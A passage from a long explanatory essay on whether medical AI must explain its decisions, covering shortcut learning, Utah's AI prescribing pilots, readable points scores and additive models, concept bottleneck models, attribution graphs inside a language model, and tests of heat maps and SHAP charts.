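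A shortcut poses a similar problem, because a system that relies on one can do well in a test where the shortcut still works. A hospital can detect some of these failures by running the software on its own recent patients before anyone acts on the results. It would see a fall in accuracy even if nobody knew the cause, as happened when the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues was tested on X-rays from Indiana. But if the new hospital also uses portable scanners mainly for its sickest patients, a system that relies on the scanner will pass. It could fail a year later, when the hospital starts using portable scanners for routine films.

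Monitoring after release is supposed to catch that kind of change. It works best for false alarms, because flagged patients usually get further tests. Missed patients are harder to find. In the example with 2% prevalence, a hospital that fully tested 500 randomly chosen unflagged patients would expect to find about one with the disease. If the system's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the hospital would expect to find about two. A single sample of that size is too small to show whether sensitivity has fallen.

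Overtreatment is harder still to detect. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that grades the severity of cancer and has learned to associate a postcode near a toxic factory with serious disease. The factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm keeps grading cancers from that postcode as serious. Surgeons remove tumours that would never have caused harm, and because the patients do well, the treatment looks successful in the records. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal the mistake.

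Subgroup results, local tests and monitoring can catch faults that affect many patients, but they can miss rare exceptions and unnecessary treatment. A good reason to want a faithful explanation is that it might show, from a single case, that the scanner or the postcode had raised the score.

### Whether doctors meet the same standard

Those who would rely on performance also accuse their opponents of holding AI and doctors to different standards. Menon and colleagues noted that a doctor may have an intuition first and find reasons for it afterwards. If she says she suspected an embolism because of the swollen calf, her account could be a sincere reconstruction and have much the same standing as a language model's stated reason.

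London similarly argues that clinicians often go beyond what any trial has shown when they adjust treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses. It may be unclear what information they used, and equally qualified colleagues might decide differently. Durán and Jongsma cite an argument by Zerilli and colleagues against the common assumptions that AI should meet a higher standard of transparency than people do and that others can effectively inspect human decisions. If patients accept a doctor's diagnosis without a verified account of how it was reached, it seems inconsistent to reject equally accurate software for lacking one.

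One reply is that colleagues can question a doctor. They can ask whether she considered the recent knee operation, or what she would conclude if the CT scan were clear. Her answers may not reveal how she first thought of an embolism, but they show whether she can defend the diagnosis now, and she may change her mind while answering. An image classifier can't answer such questions but a language model can, so this reply is weaker against systems that include one.

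Another reply is that doctors share a training, so a radiologist knows roughly what other radiologists look for and which mistakes they make when tired or inexperienced. Software can fail on a film that any of them would find easy. But doctors trained the same way can also learn the same mistakes, as surgeons did with radical mastectomy, and software that errs differently may catch some of these.

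A flaw in a widely used model can also harm far more patients than one doctor's bad habit, because the model may be running in hundreds of hospitals. This justifies asking more of software, but the extra requirement could be more testing, which is relatively easy to do with software. A hospital can run 10,000 stored films through a system overnight and repeat the test after every update, whereas few doctors have ever had their own sensitivity measured.

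The double-standard argument refutes the view that a diagnosis is acceptable only with a faithful account of what produced it, because human diagnoses would fail that test too. But colleagues do expect a doctor to defend a diagnosis under questioning, and the argument doesn't show that software can do this. Pierce and colleagues see merit in both positions. They think accuracy is enough to justify acting for current patients, as long as researchers keep looking for the causal explanations that would improve care for future ones.

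### Utah's prescribing pilots

The US state of Utah is gradually reducing supervision of AI systems that prescribe, as physicians check their decisions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported on 5 October that a system from Nolla Health would write first prescriptions for acne. Utah's earlier pilots had allowed AI only to renew clinicians' existing prescriptions.

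*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a system that uses facial images and structured clinical data to choose from preapproved topical treatments. It doesn't cover severe acne. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample every week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

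These reviews test whether a physician agrees with the prescription, whatever the system's reasons for it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published the required rates of agreement for another pilot, in which the company Legion's AI renews psychiatric medication. Agreement must exceed 98% for the first 250 requests and 99% for the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. A rate of 96% would fail Legion's first stage, though choosing a new treatment leaves more room for reasonable disagreement than renewing an old one.

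Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of performance. It shows that the system prescribes as physicians would, but not that patients' skin improved, and a mistake that physicians and the system both make would count as a success. Physicians who see the system's choice before making their own may approve it too readily. Even if the first 100 patients had no serious problems, the true rate of such problems could still be as high as about 3%. That rate may be tolerable for a system that prescribes creams for mild acne, but it would not be for one that diagnoses pneumonia.

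Utah's regulators look beyond the raw rate. In the state's first pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, and Doctronic grades each disagreement between the AI and a physician on a published scale of medical risk. About three months after the launch, the state's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents and no disagreement graded above "minor-to-moderate risk". The state did not yet have robust evidence that patients had benefited.

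On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. State officials refused the next day, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They invited the board to examine the rates of agreement as the data came in. Physicians will no longer review every renewal in the pilot's later stages, so the state's reason for refusing will no longer apply.

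Sara Gerke, one of the lawyers who joined Babic in arguing for clinical trials rather than explanations, has a different concern about the acne pilot. She told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device that the FDA should have reviewed before the pilot began.

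## The case for models whose workings can be read

In Utah's pilots, a physician can approve or reject a prescription without knowing how the software chose it. Some computer scientists think medicine should not settle for this. They share the doubts about explanations that a separate method adds afterwards, and conclude that a substantive explanation has to come from the model itself. Developers can build a model simple enough to read, or researchers can trace the computation inside a large one.

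### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

The best-known argument for readable models is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Like Babic and colleagues, Rudin objects to explaining an opaque model with a second model that imitates it. If their outputs match for 90% of patients, a doctor can't tell whether her patient is among the other 10%.

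An imitation can also reproduce the original's answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped reproduce them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so software that used only those two could have produced much the same scores. Similarly, an imitation of the pneumonia classifier might reproduce its scores from the haze in the lung while the classifier relied on the portable scanner.

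Rudin adds that opaque models are hard to combine with information from outside the database. In the case of the woman with the swollen calf, a doctor who can see that a score doesn't include recent operations knows to count the knee replacement separately. With an opaque model, the doctor might count it twice, because the model could have already inferred the operation from the patient's prescriptions.

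Long lists of inputs also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). For a score with five entries, about 5% of the forms will.

### How to read a points score

Doctors have written hundreds of point-based scores by hand, and software can now derive them from data. Rudin gives one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Four of its five yes-or-no items, which cover earlier arrests and being 18 to 24 at release, add a point each. The fifth, being 40 or older, subtracts a point.

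| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

These risks come from the same formula as the simple risk score described earlier, with every weight equal to 1 or −1 and b = −1. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table is the whole model, so anyone can use it to answer what-if questions exactly. For example, a 22-year-old with two points has a risk of 73%, but at 30 the same person would have one point and a risk of 50%.

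To find such a score, the software looks for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that minimise

average prediction error + λ × number of items used

where λ is the loss of accuracy that the developer will accept to remove one item. With 46 possible inputs there are roughly 10⁶¹ combinations of points, far too many to try one by one, but Rudin reports that recent algorithms can find the best or nearly the best score within minutes for a moderate number of inputs. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months adding and removing items by hand before using such an algorithm. Their work led to a World Health Organization questionnaire that screens adults for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

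### The asthma rule

A points score treats everyone over 40 alike. An additive model is more flexible because it gives each input its own curve. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used one to predict which pneumonia patients would die:

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

A doctor can look at each f as a curve on a graph. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5 °C adds about 1 to the total. An 86-year-old with such a fever has a total of −0.85, a risk of 30%, if nothing else changes it. For a 45-year-old with the same fever, the risk would be 19%. The model also has ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, which appear as small coloured grids.

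The study grew out of a project in the mid-1990s that aimed to treat low-risk pneumonia patients at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. Another team member's method produced if-then rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers showed the rule to the project's doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Patients with asthma usually went straight to hospital, often to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Slides by Caruana (2017) add that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

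The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. A hospital that used them to decide whom to admit could have sent home the patients who most needed treatment. The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as removing asthma from the inputs. But they had no way to find out what else needed fixing, so they rejected the networks and chose logistic regression.

The additive model found the asthma pattern again in 14,199 patients from that project. Its curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. The heart-rate curve revealed a gap in the records. It was flat between 40 and 120 because the data contained no values in that range. Someone had apparently coded them all as normal, with a value of 0.

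Reading the model showed how asthma affected the score but not why asthma patients died less often, because none of the 46 inputs recorded intensive care. Only people who knew how hospitals treat asthma could explain that. For chronic lung disease and chest pain, Caruana and colleagues merely suspect a similar cause. They are also unsure why risk jumps slightly at age 67, though retirement and changes in health insurance might explain it.

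Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on the model's purpose. According to slides by Caruana (2022), the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive. It becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

An expert can easily edit the model to delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. But the data can't show how much to raise it, and nobody could ethically withhold treatment to find out. Deleting asthma and retraining might also shift part of the pattern to related inputs, such as wheezing.

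This case counts against relying on test results alone. The patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so the asthma rule would raise the model's score on an ordinary accuracy test, and correcting it might well lower the score slightly. A prospective trial could expose the problem, but only after the hospital had sent some asthma patients home.

Models also become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. For each patient, they listed only the terms that raised the score most. For one patient, with a predicted risk of 93%, the top six were all drugs, including several for cancer and one for the nausea caused by chemotherapy. Together, these terms multiplied the predicted odds of readmission by more than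 four. A doctor could use that list, but a regulator looking for another asthma rule would have to examine thousands of curves.

### Whether readability costs accuracy

Caruana and colleagues compared their additive models with random forests and LogitBoost, which combine many small models into one that nobody can easily read. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
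|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes, term by term | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The best readable model did at least as well as the other models on pneumonia and about as well on readmission. The neural networks of the 1990s had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so they would have roughly tied with the additive model. On another dataset from that project, their lead over logistic regression was much larger, at 0.86 to 0.77. Comparing neural networks only with logistic regression can therefore overstate how much performance is lost by using a readable model.

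Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for data of this kind, where each column already means something. She reasons that many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. This makes an accurate readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one, and finding it may take considerable time and expertise.

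Image models are harder to read, because a pixel means nothing by itself. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) replaced the internal numbers of medical image models with features that a language model could describe in words. Ten features, few enough for a doctor to read, recovered at most 87.8% of the original performance. Using more features should recover more, but would give a doctor more to read.

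### Image models that use named concepts

One way to make an image model readable is to have it compare parts of a picture with stored examples. Rudin describes a network that labels a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those parts of sparrows in the training images. The network multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to determine the label. Such networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were adapted from. But they still compute similarity from numbers that people can't interpret. A doctor might learn that a patch of lung resembles a patch in an earlier pneumonia film without learning whether the two match in haze or in the brightness of the film.

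Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use words instead. One part of the model scores the image for named concepts, and another part computes the diagnosis from those scores. An invented model for chest films might use this formula:

log odds of pneumonia = −6 + 10 × haze − 4 × enlarged heart

If the model scores a film 0.9 for haze and 0.1 for an enlarged heart, it calculates a 93% probability of pneumonia. If the radiologist sees that the heart is clearly enlarged and changes that score to 1, the probability falls to 27%. The scores show her why the model gave pneumonia a high probability, and she can correct the heart score if it is wrong.

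The weakness of this design is leakage, in which a concept score carries information unrelated to the concept it is named for. If developers train both parts together to get the diagnosis right, the training favours any signal that helps, including signs of a portable scanner. The model might give two equally hazy films different scores, 0.8 for one from a fixed scanner and 0.9 for one from a portable scanner. Either score would look reasonable to a radiologist, but the difference multiplies the model's estimated odds of pneumonia by 2.7, raising the probability from 83% to 93%.

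Developers can reduce leakage by training the concept scores only on radiologists' labels, or by rounding each score to yes or no. Rounding discards real differences between faint and dense haze, so it may reduce accuracy. Neither step makes the concept scorer itself readable, and its haze score may still depend partly on the scanner. Developers can test for this by adding or removing signs of the scanner in an image and checking whether the haze score changes.

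Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether named concepts controlled the answers of Steerling-8B, a language model with 33,732 medical concepts built in. They gave it descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent attention. In the physician-written cases, it missed 85 of 132 hazards. The researchers then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. Oddly, the best setting switched these concepts off. It corrected 17 of the misses but made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, a statistically indistinguishable result.

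At least on this task, then, a clinician would have had little basis for reading Steerling's active concepts as its reasons. Basu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a model can learn to send information by routes that bypass its concepts. The Steerling result concerns one small model and may not apply to concept models that use images, but it shows why a concept's name needs testing as much as any other explanation.

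### Tracing one answer inside a language model

Large language models have no such list of curves or concepts. Researchers can try to recover one from the numbers inside the model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites those numbers as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. If x is the original list, W and V are tables of weights, and b and c are constants, the calculation is:

features: z = max(0, Wx + b)

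reconstruction: x̂ = Vz + c

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a penalty on the total size of the features. The penalty pushes the software to describe each input with a few active features. A person or another model then looks at the texts or images that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name, such as "preeclampsia", which can be wrong.

A sparse autoencoder describes the features in a model at one point in its computation. Researchers also need to know how one set of features produces the next to trace the computation. For their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues trained a related tool, a transcoder with 30 million features, to imitate the calculations of the model's neurons. They used it to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features activated which others as the model produced one word. They removed links that had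 little effect on the answer and grouped similar features by hand.

In the preeclampsia case, the prompt asked which one other symptom to check. The graph showed these steps:

1. The prompt activated features for pregnancy, pain under the right ribs, headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests.
2. Those features activated features for preeclampsia. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure, and the rest contributed weakly.
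3. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disease became active at the same time.
4. The preeclampsia features activated features for other signs of the disease, including visual disturbances and protein in the urine, which were the model's two likeliest answers.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that if the model had only been repeating familiar medical phrases, the graph's links would have run straight from the words in the prompt to "visual disturbances", without passing through a diagnosis.

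The graph describes an imitation of Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues had to check it on Claude itself, which they did by suppressing the preeclampsia features. This changed the model's question to one about appetite and switched off the features for the disease's other signs. The new question matched the gallbladder alternative already visible in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the final answer, such as this one, because some of the changes in other features follow automatically from how they run these experiments. Forcing features to unusual values shows that they can change the answer, but only roughly indicates how much they contributed in the ordinary run.

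Three further cases gave mixed results. A woman's sudden headache at the gym activated features for bleeding around the brain, which led to a question about neck stiffness. A student's fever and stiff neck activated features for meningitis, which led to a question about a rash. The model's question for the third patient, a man with swollen ankles and worsening breathlessness, was harder to explain. It asked about chest pain, which is a good way to distinguish heart failure from a blocked heart artery, and it wrote a fluent rationale. But the features for a blocked artery received only weak input from any of the symptoms listed. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the frequency of chest pain in each disease or the danger of a blocked artery had influenced the choice. The graph therefore didn't show why the model chose this question over others, which is what a doctor would most want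 to know.

### What the graphs miss

The method worked well on about a quarter of prompts, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model did. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the model exactly, and the graph represents the difference with "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The transcoder could also reach the same result as the model through different steps.

The graphs also don't explain attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another. They take its pattern as given. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude in which year the Second World War ended, with three lettered options, the graph linked the answer "B" to a feature for the letter beside the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified that option. A graph for a multiple-choice question about a diagnosis could leave out the same step.

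The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, yet a model may misdiagnose a patient because it failed to register something. If it overlooked the knee operation, the graph would show the features that led to the diagnosis of pneumonia, and a researcher would notice the missing feature only by looking for it.

The work is also slow. An experienced analyst can usually understand a graph in one to two hours, and experiments take more time. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to do the grouping and labelling, but its tests cover one model and 15 reference graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to models that read both images and text, but still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit.

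### Medical models from the inside

Most medical studies look for features without tracing a full path from the input to the diagnosis. The largest set of results is in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 8,617 hospital discharge summaries through 11 open language models. Professional coders had already assigned each summary a diagnosis, which the researchers grouped into 17 broad categories such as circulatory and respiratory disease. With these expert labels, they didn't need another language model to name the features.

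In every model, the researchers found features that distinguished one category from the rest. The best single features had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.92 in one family of models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the other. These features responded to a patient's whole story more than to medical vocabulary. When they replaced a full note with the name of a disease, only two or three of the ten best features stayed active.

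Vaidyanathan and colleagues also strengthened the features while the models worked. This produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases in one family of models, a modest gain, but one that suggests the features influence the answers. In a blinded comparison, where the strength of the features differed most, it matched clinicians' preferences 76% of the time. However, these features can't explain why a model chose pneumonia over asthma, because a category as broad as respiratory disease includes both.

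Basu and colleagues got a less encouraging result from another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It caught only 65 of the 144 hazards in their 400 cases, but a simple formula applied to its internal numbers separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. They conclude that the model contained nearly perfect information about the hazards but failed to use it.

That conclusion may be too strong. Physicians had written 132 of the hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patients' messages. Sorting the cases by source alone would give an AUC of about 0.83, so part of the formula's success may come from the difference between invented and real messages. That would be the same kind of shortcut that Zech and colleagues found in chest X-rays.

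Basu and colleagues then found 3,695 sparse features associated with hazards and strengthened the top 20, but no answers changed, even at double strength. Their autoencoder may partly explain this, since they trained it on only 400 cases and it left about 1,455 features active for each token, when the method aims for only a few. Pushing the model's internal numbers in a single direction worked better, correcting 19 of 79 misses but making 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. In either case, finding a hazard feature in a model's internal numbers doesn't establish that the hazard affected the answer.

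Internal analysis has also shown how a patient's gender can influence a model. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Ahsan and colleagues, who found that information about gender was concentrated in a few middle layers. Changing the numbers in those layers altered both the patients the model described and its clinical predictions about them. Information about race was more spread out and harder to change. An auditor could use this kind of experiment to check whether a diagnosis depends on something it shouldn't.

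In radiology, *MedSAE* (2025) extracted sparse features from MedCLIP, the chest X-ray model in which Pedersen and colleagues found signs of shortcuts. Another AI model, MedGemma, named the features, and the study says that medical experts still need to validate them. In pathology, *SCALE* (2026) converts the 1,536 numbers that describe each small tile of a tissue slide into 12,288 features, and treats each as a candidate for a visible tissue pattern. Each feature remains a candidate until a pathologist has checked its name and an experiment has shown that it affects the diagnosis.

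Two laboratories might also extract different features from the same model. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026), a paper on grading prostate cancer, cites a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title describes this problem for autoencoders trained on the same data. Broad categories may be more stable. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on a medical version of one model, it recovered similar directions for all 17 categories.

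### What a regulator could use now

A regulator could already use a readable model built from a modest number of clinical measurements. The manufacturer could submit every curve, and doctors who know how hospitals treat the disease could look for patterns like the asthma rule. The file could also record which curves an expert had redrawn, and why. A company using such a model could easily comply with the European court's ruling in the Dun & Bradstreet case, since it could read off the principles it had actually applied. In 2018, Rudin worried that European law might accept an explanation unfaithful to the model.

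Rudin proposes that regulators ban an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. A milder proposal would require companies that introduce opaque models to report how accurate a readable one would be. The milder version seems more practical because it would give a regulator a figure to weigh, such as ten more missed patients in 10,000, and make companies try the readable model first. Companies could still put little effort into the readable model, so a regulator would need to see how they built it.

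A concept-based model could give a regulator concept scores to inspect for the 03:12 chest film, provided the manufacturer had tested those scores for leakage. An opaque network would still compute the scores from the film before the readable part of the model used them.

Tracing can't yet dependably explain each diagnosis, but it can help confirm a specific fault. If researchers found a feature for portable scanners in a pneumonia model, and suppressing it lowered the scores of patients with clear lungs, a regulator would have good grounds to demand changes. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so a search that finds nothing should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous.

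## Do heat maps and feature scores show what the model used?

Clinicians are far more likely to see a heat map or a list of feature scores than a trace of the model's internal computation. Tracing takes an expert hours for each answer, while software can produce heat maps and feature scores automatically, even for a model whose workings nobody understands. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) reports that many large vendors of chest X-ray software use heat maps to show where on the film the disease is. Heat maps and feature scores are both post hoc explanations, so their faithfulness needs testing.

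### How a heat map is made

Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the pixels of a film, and f(x) the classifier's pneumonia score. The simplest heat map colours each pixel i by its gradient:

∂f / ∂xᵢ

A gradient heat map is based on the rate at which the model's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter and the rest of the film stayed the same. The software can calculate this rate for all 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 film in one backward pass through the network.

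A gradient can be misleading because it shows only how tiny changes to the image would affect the score. Suppose a model returns 0.9 whenever haze covers more than a tenth of the lung. If haze covers half of a patient's lung, slightly more or less of it doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero even though the haze is the whole reason for the score.

Integrated gradients, a later method, avoids this by starting from a baseline image b, fading in the patient's film and averaging the gradients along the way:

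IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the path from b to x

The pixels' shares then add up to the difference between the film's score and the baseline's. According to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026), the baseline is typically a black image. This is an awkward choice for X-rays because a pixel that is black in both images gets a share of zero (xᵢ − bᵢ = 0), and the air around a collapsed lung looks nearly black. The map could therefore give almost no credit to the area that shows the disease.

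Grad-CAM, the method that most of the studies below use, works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. That layer holds a small grid of numbers, Fᵏ, for each pattern k that the network has learned to detect. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, give the formula:

heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖFᵏ)

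Here αₖ is the average gradient of the disease's score with respect to grid k. The resulting map is coarse: Saporta and colleagues describe 14-by-14 maps stretched over films about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square roughly 140 pixels across. The stretching creates the smooth edges. A cell's numbers can also depend on pixels well outside it, because earlier layers mix information from neighbouring areas.

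### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP does a similar job for a list of findings. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in 2017, adapting the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payout among players according to what each one contributes. In SHAP the players are the patient's findings and the payout is the model's output. The score for finding i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

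- n is the number of findings.
- S is a group of findings that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of findings in it. The sum Σ covers every such group, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the model's output when the findings in S have the patient's values and all the others have baseline values.
- v(S ∪ {i}) is the output when finding i has the patient's value too.
- n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1, the number of orders in which one could add the findings, and 0! is 1.

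The first bracket is the share of those orders in which the findings in S, and no others, come before i. So φᵢ is the average change in the output when finding i is added, over every possible order.

Two invented models score patients on two findings, fever and haze on the film. Model A returns 0.8 only if both are present. Model B adds 0.4 for each finding present. The baseline is a patient with neither.

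| Findings present | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Haze only | 0 | 0.4 |
| Fever only | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

For a patient with both findings, each score is an average over the two orders in which the findings can be added. In model A, haze adds nothing if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its score is (0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.4. In model B, it adds 0.4 either way, so its score is also 0.4. Fever scores 0.4 in both models for the same reasons. A doctor would see the same chart from both models, with two equal bars.

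If the next patient has haze but no fever, model A returns 0 and model B returns 0.4. A reader could not have predicted this from the first patient's SHAP charts, even though both charts are exact. SHAP averages the answers to several what-if questions, but a substantive explanation needs each answer separately.

Changing the baseline can make the charts differ. Against a baseline patient with haze but no fever, fever scores 0.8 in model A and 0.4 in model B. Developers can also calculate a separate number for each pair of findings, but a model with 46 inputs, like the additive pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, has 1,035 pairs. It also has about 70 trillion groups S, so SHAP programs generally estimate the scores instead of computing them exactly. Mixing real and baseline values can create patients who don't exist, such as a pregnant 80-year-old, and the model's outputs for them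 still affect the scores.

Under the guide BS/AAMI 34971, as MHRA summarises it, explanations should include feature weightings where possible. The makers of models A and B could both comply by supplying the same chart.

### Where the model looked

Suppose the heat map for the 03:12 chest film is bright over the right lung. A doctor might conclude that the model relied on that part of the film, that it detected haze there, and that the haze is why it answered pneumonia rather than heart failure. These are separate claims, and most research has tested only the first.

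A heat map must at least depend on the model it explains. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced trained networks' weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer and working back, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could learn only by memorising the images. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. But guided backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps after the weights were randomised. It behaved much like an edge detector, which outlines objects without using any model. With random weights, integrated gradients scrambled which pixels counted for and against the answer, but the outline of a bird in the picture remained, so a viewer could easily have missed the change.

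*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the choice of images had influenced these results. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. The paper still accepts that a map can't explain a model if it doesn't depend on that model.

Grad-CAM also passed the randomisation test on two chest X-ray models. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into patches and uses attention to relate them. When they randomised the final layer, the new maps had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.03 and −0.13).

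A map can depend on the model and still be wrong about it. A stricter test checks whether the model's score falls further when the map's highest-ranked pixels are removed first than when its lowest-ranked pixels are. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, ran this test on three networks that classify mammograms, using Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and a method that blurs one small area at a time. The maps passed in 94% to 99% of the images. This is good evidence that they contain information about what the networks use, though a map can pass even if it ranks pixels only slightly better than chance.

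The result also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven kinds of map on a transformer that reads breast MRI scans. They removed patches in order of importance and averaged the model's remaining confidence, so a lower number means that the map found the important patches sooner. These are the results for the two strongest methods and for a random order:

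| What replaced each patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| The scan's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Nothing (the model skipped the patch) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

When patches of the scan were blacked out, the best maps did hardly better than chance. Poolpol and colleagues think the altered scans looked so unlike real ones that the model lost confidence no matter which patches were missing. They prefer making the transformer skip the patches, and that test shows a clear advantage for both methods. A manufacturer could choose the test that makes its map look best, so a regulator would need to know how the test worked as well as the result.

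*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports a test on chest X-rays that kept only the highest-ranked parts of each image. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, lower than the 0.683 for a random mask. The paper advises caution about the test, partly because Grad-CAM's maps had looked more focused. But a focused appearance only makes a map more plausible. It doesn't show that the model used the highlighted areas, so the test result may be correct.

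### Comparing maps with radiologists

Many studies check heat maps against the places where radiologists mark disease. Saporta and colleagues tested seven heat-map methods this way on ten chest X-ray findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group did the same to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its hottest pixel fell inside the outlined area 29.4% less often than the point chosen by the benchmark radiologists, and its overlap with the outlines was 26.6% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, which tend to be small. For consolidation, where fluid or pus fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the benchmark radiologists'.

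The strangest results were for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes. The model detected them with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's hottest pixel fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Either the map was wrong about what the model used, or the model was detecting the devices partly from something else in the film. Saporta and colleagues point out that a comparison with radiologists can't distinguish these explanations. A faithful map of a model that relies on a shortcut should also score badly in that comparison.

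Jaheen found that the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on or very near the cancer in 44% of images of dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour, and in 58% of the others. Much of the difference arose because the cancers in dense breasts were more often clusters of tiny calcium specks, which the maps located poorly. Jaheen then digitally replaced each cancer with the surrounding tissue. The networks' scores fell less for dense breasts, so they had relied less on the cancers there. Some of the maps that missed the cancer may therefore have correctly shown what the networks used.

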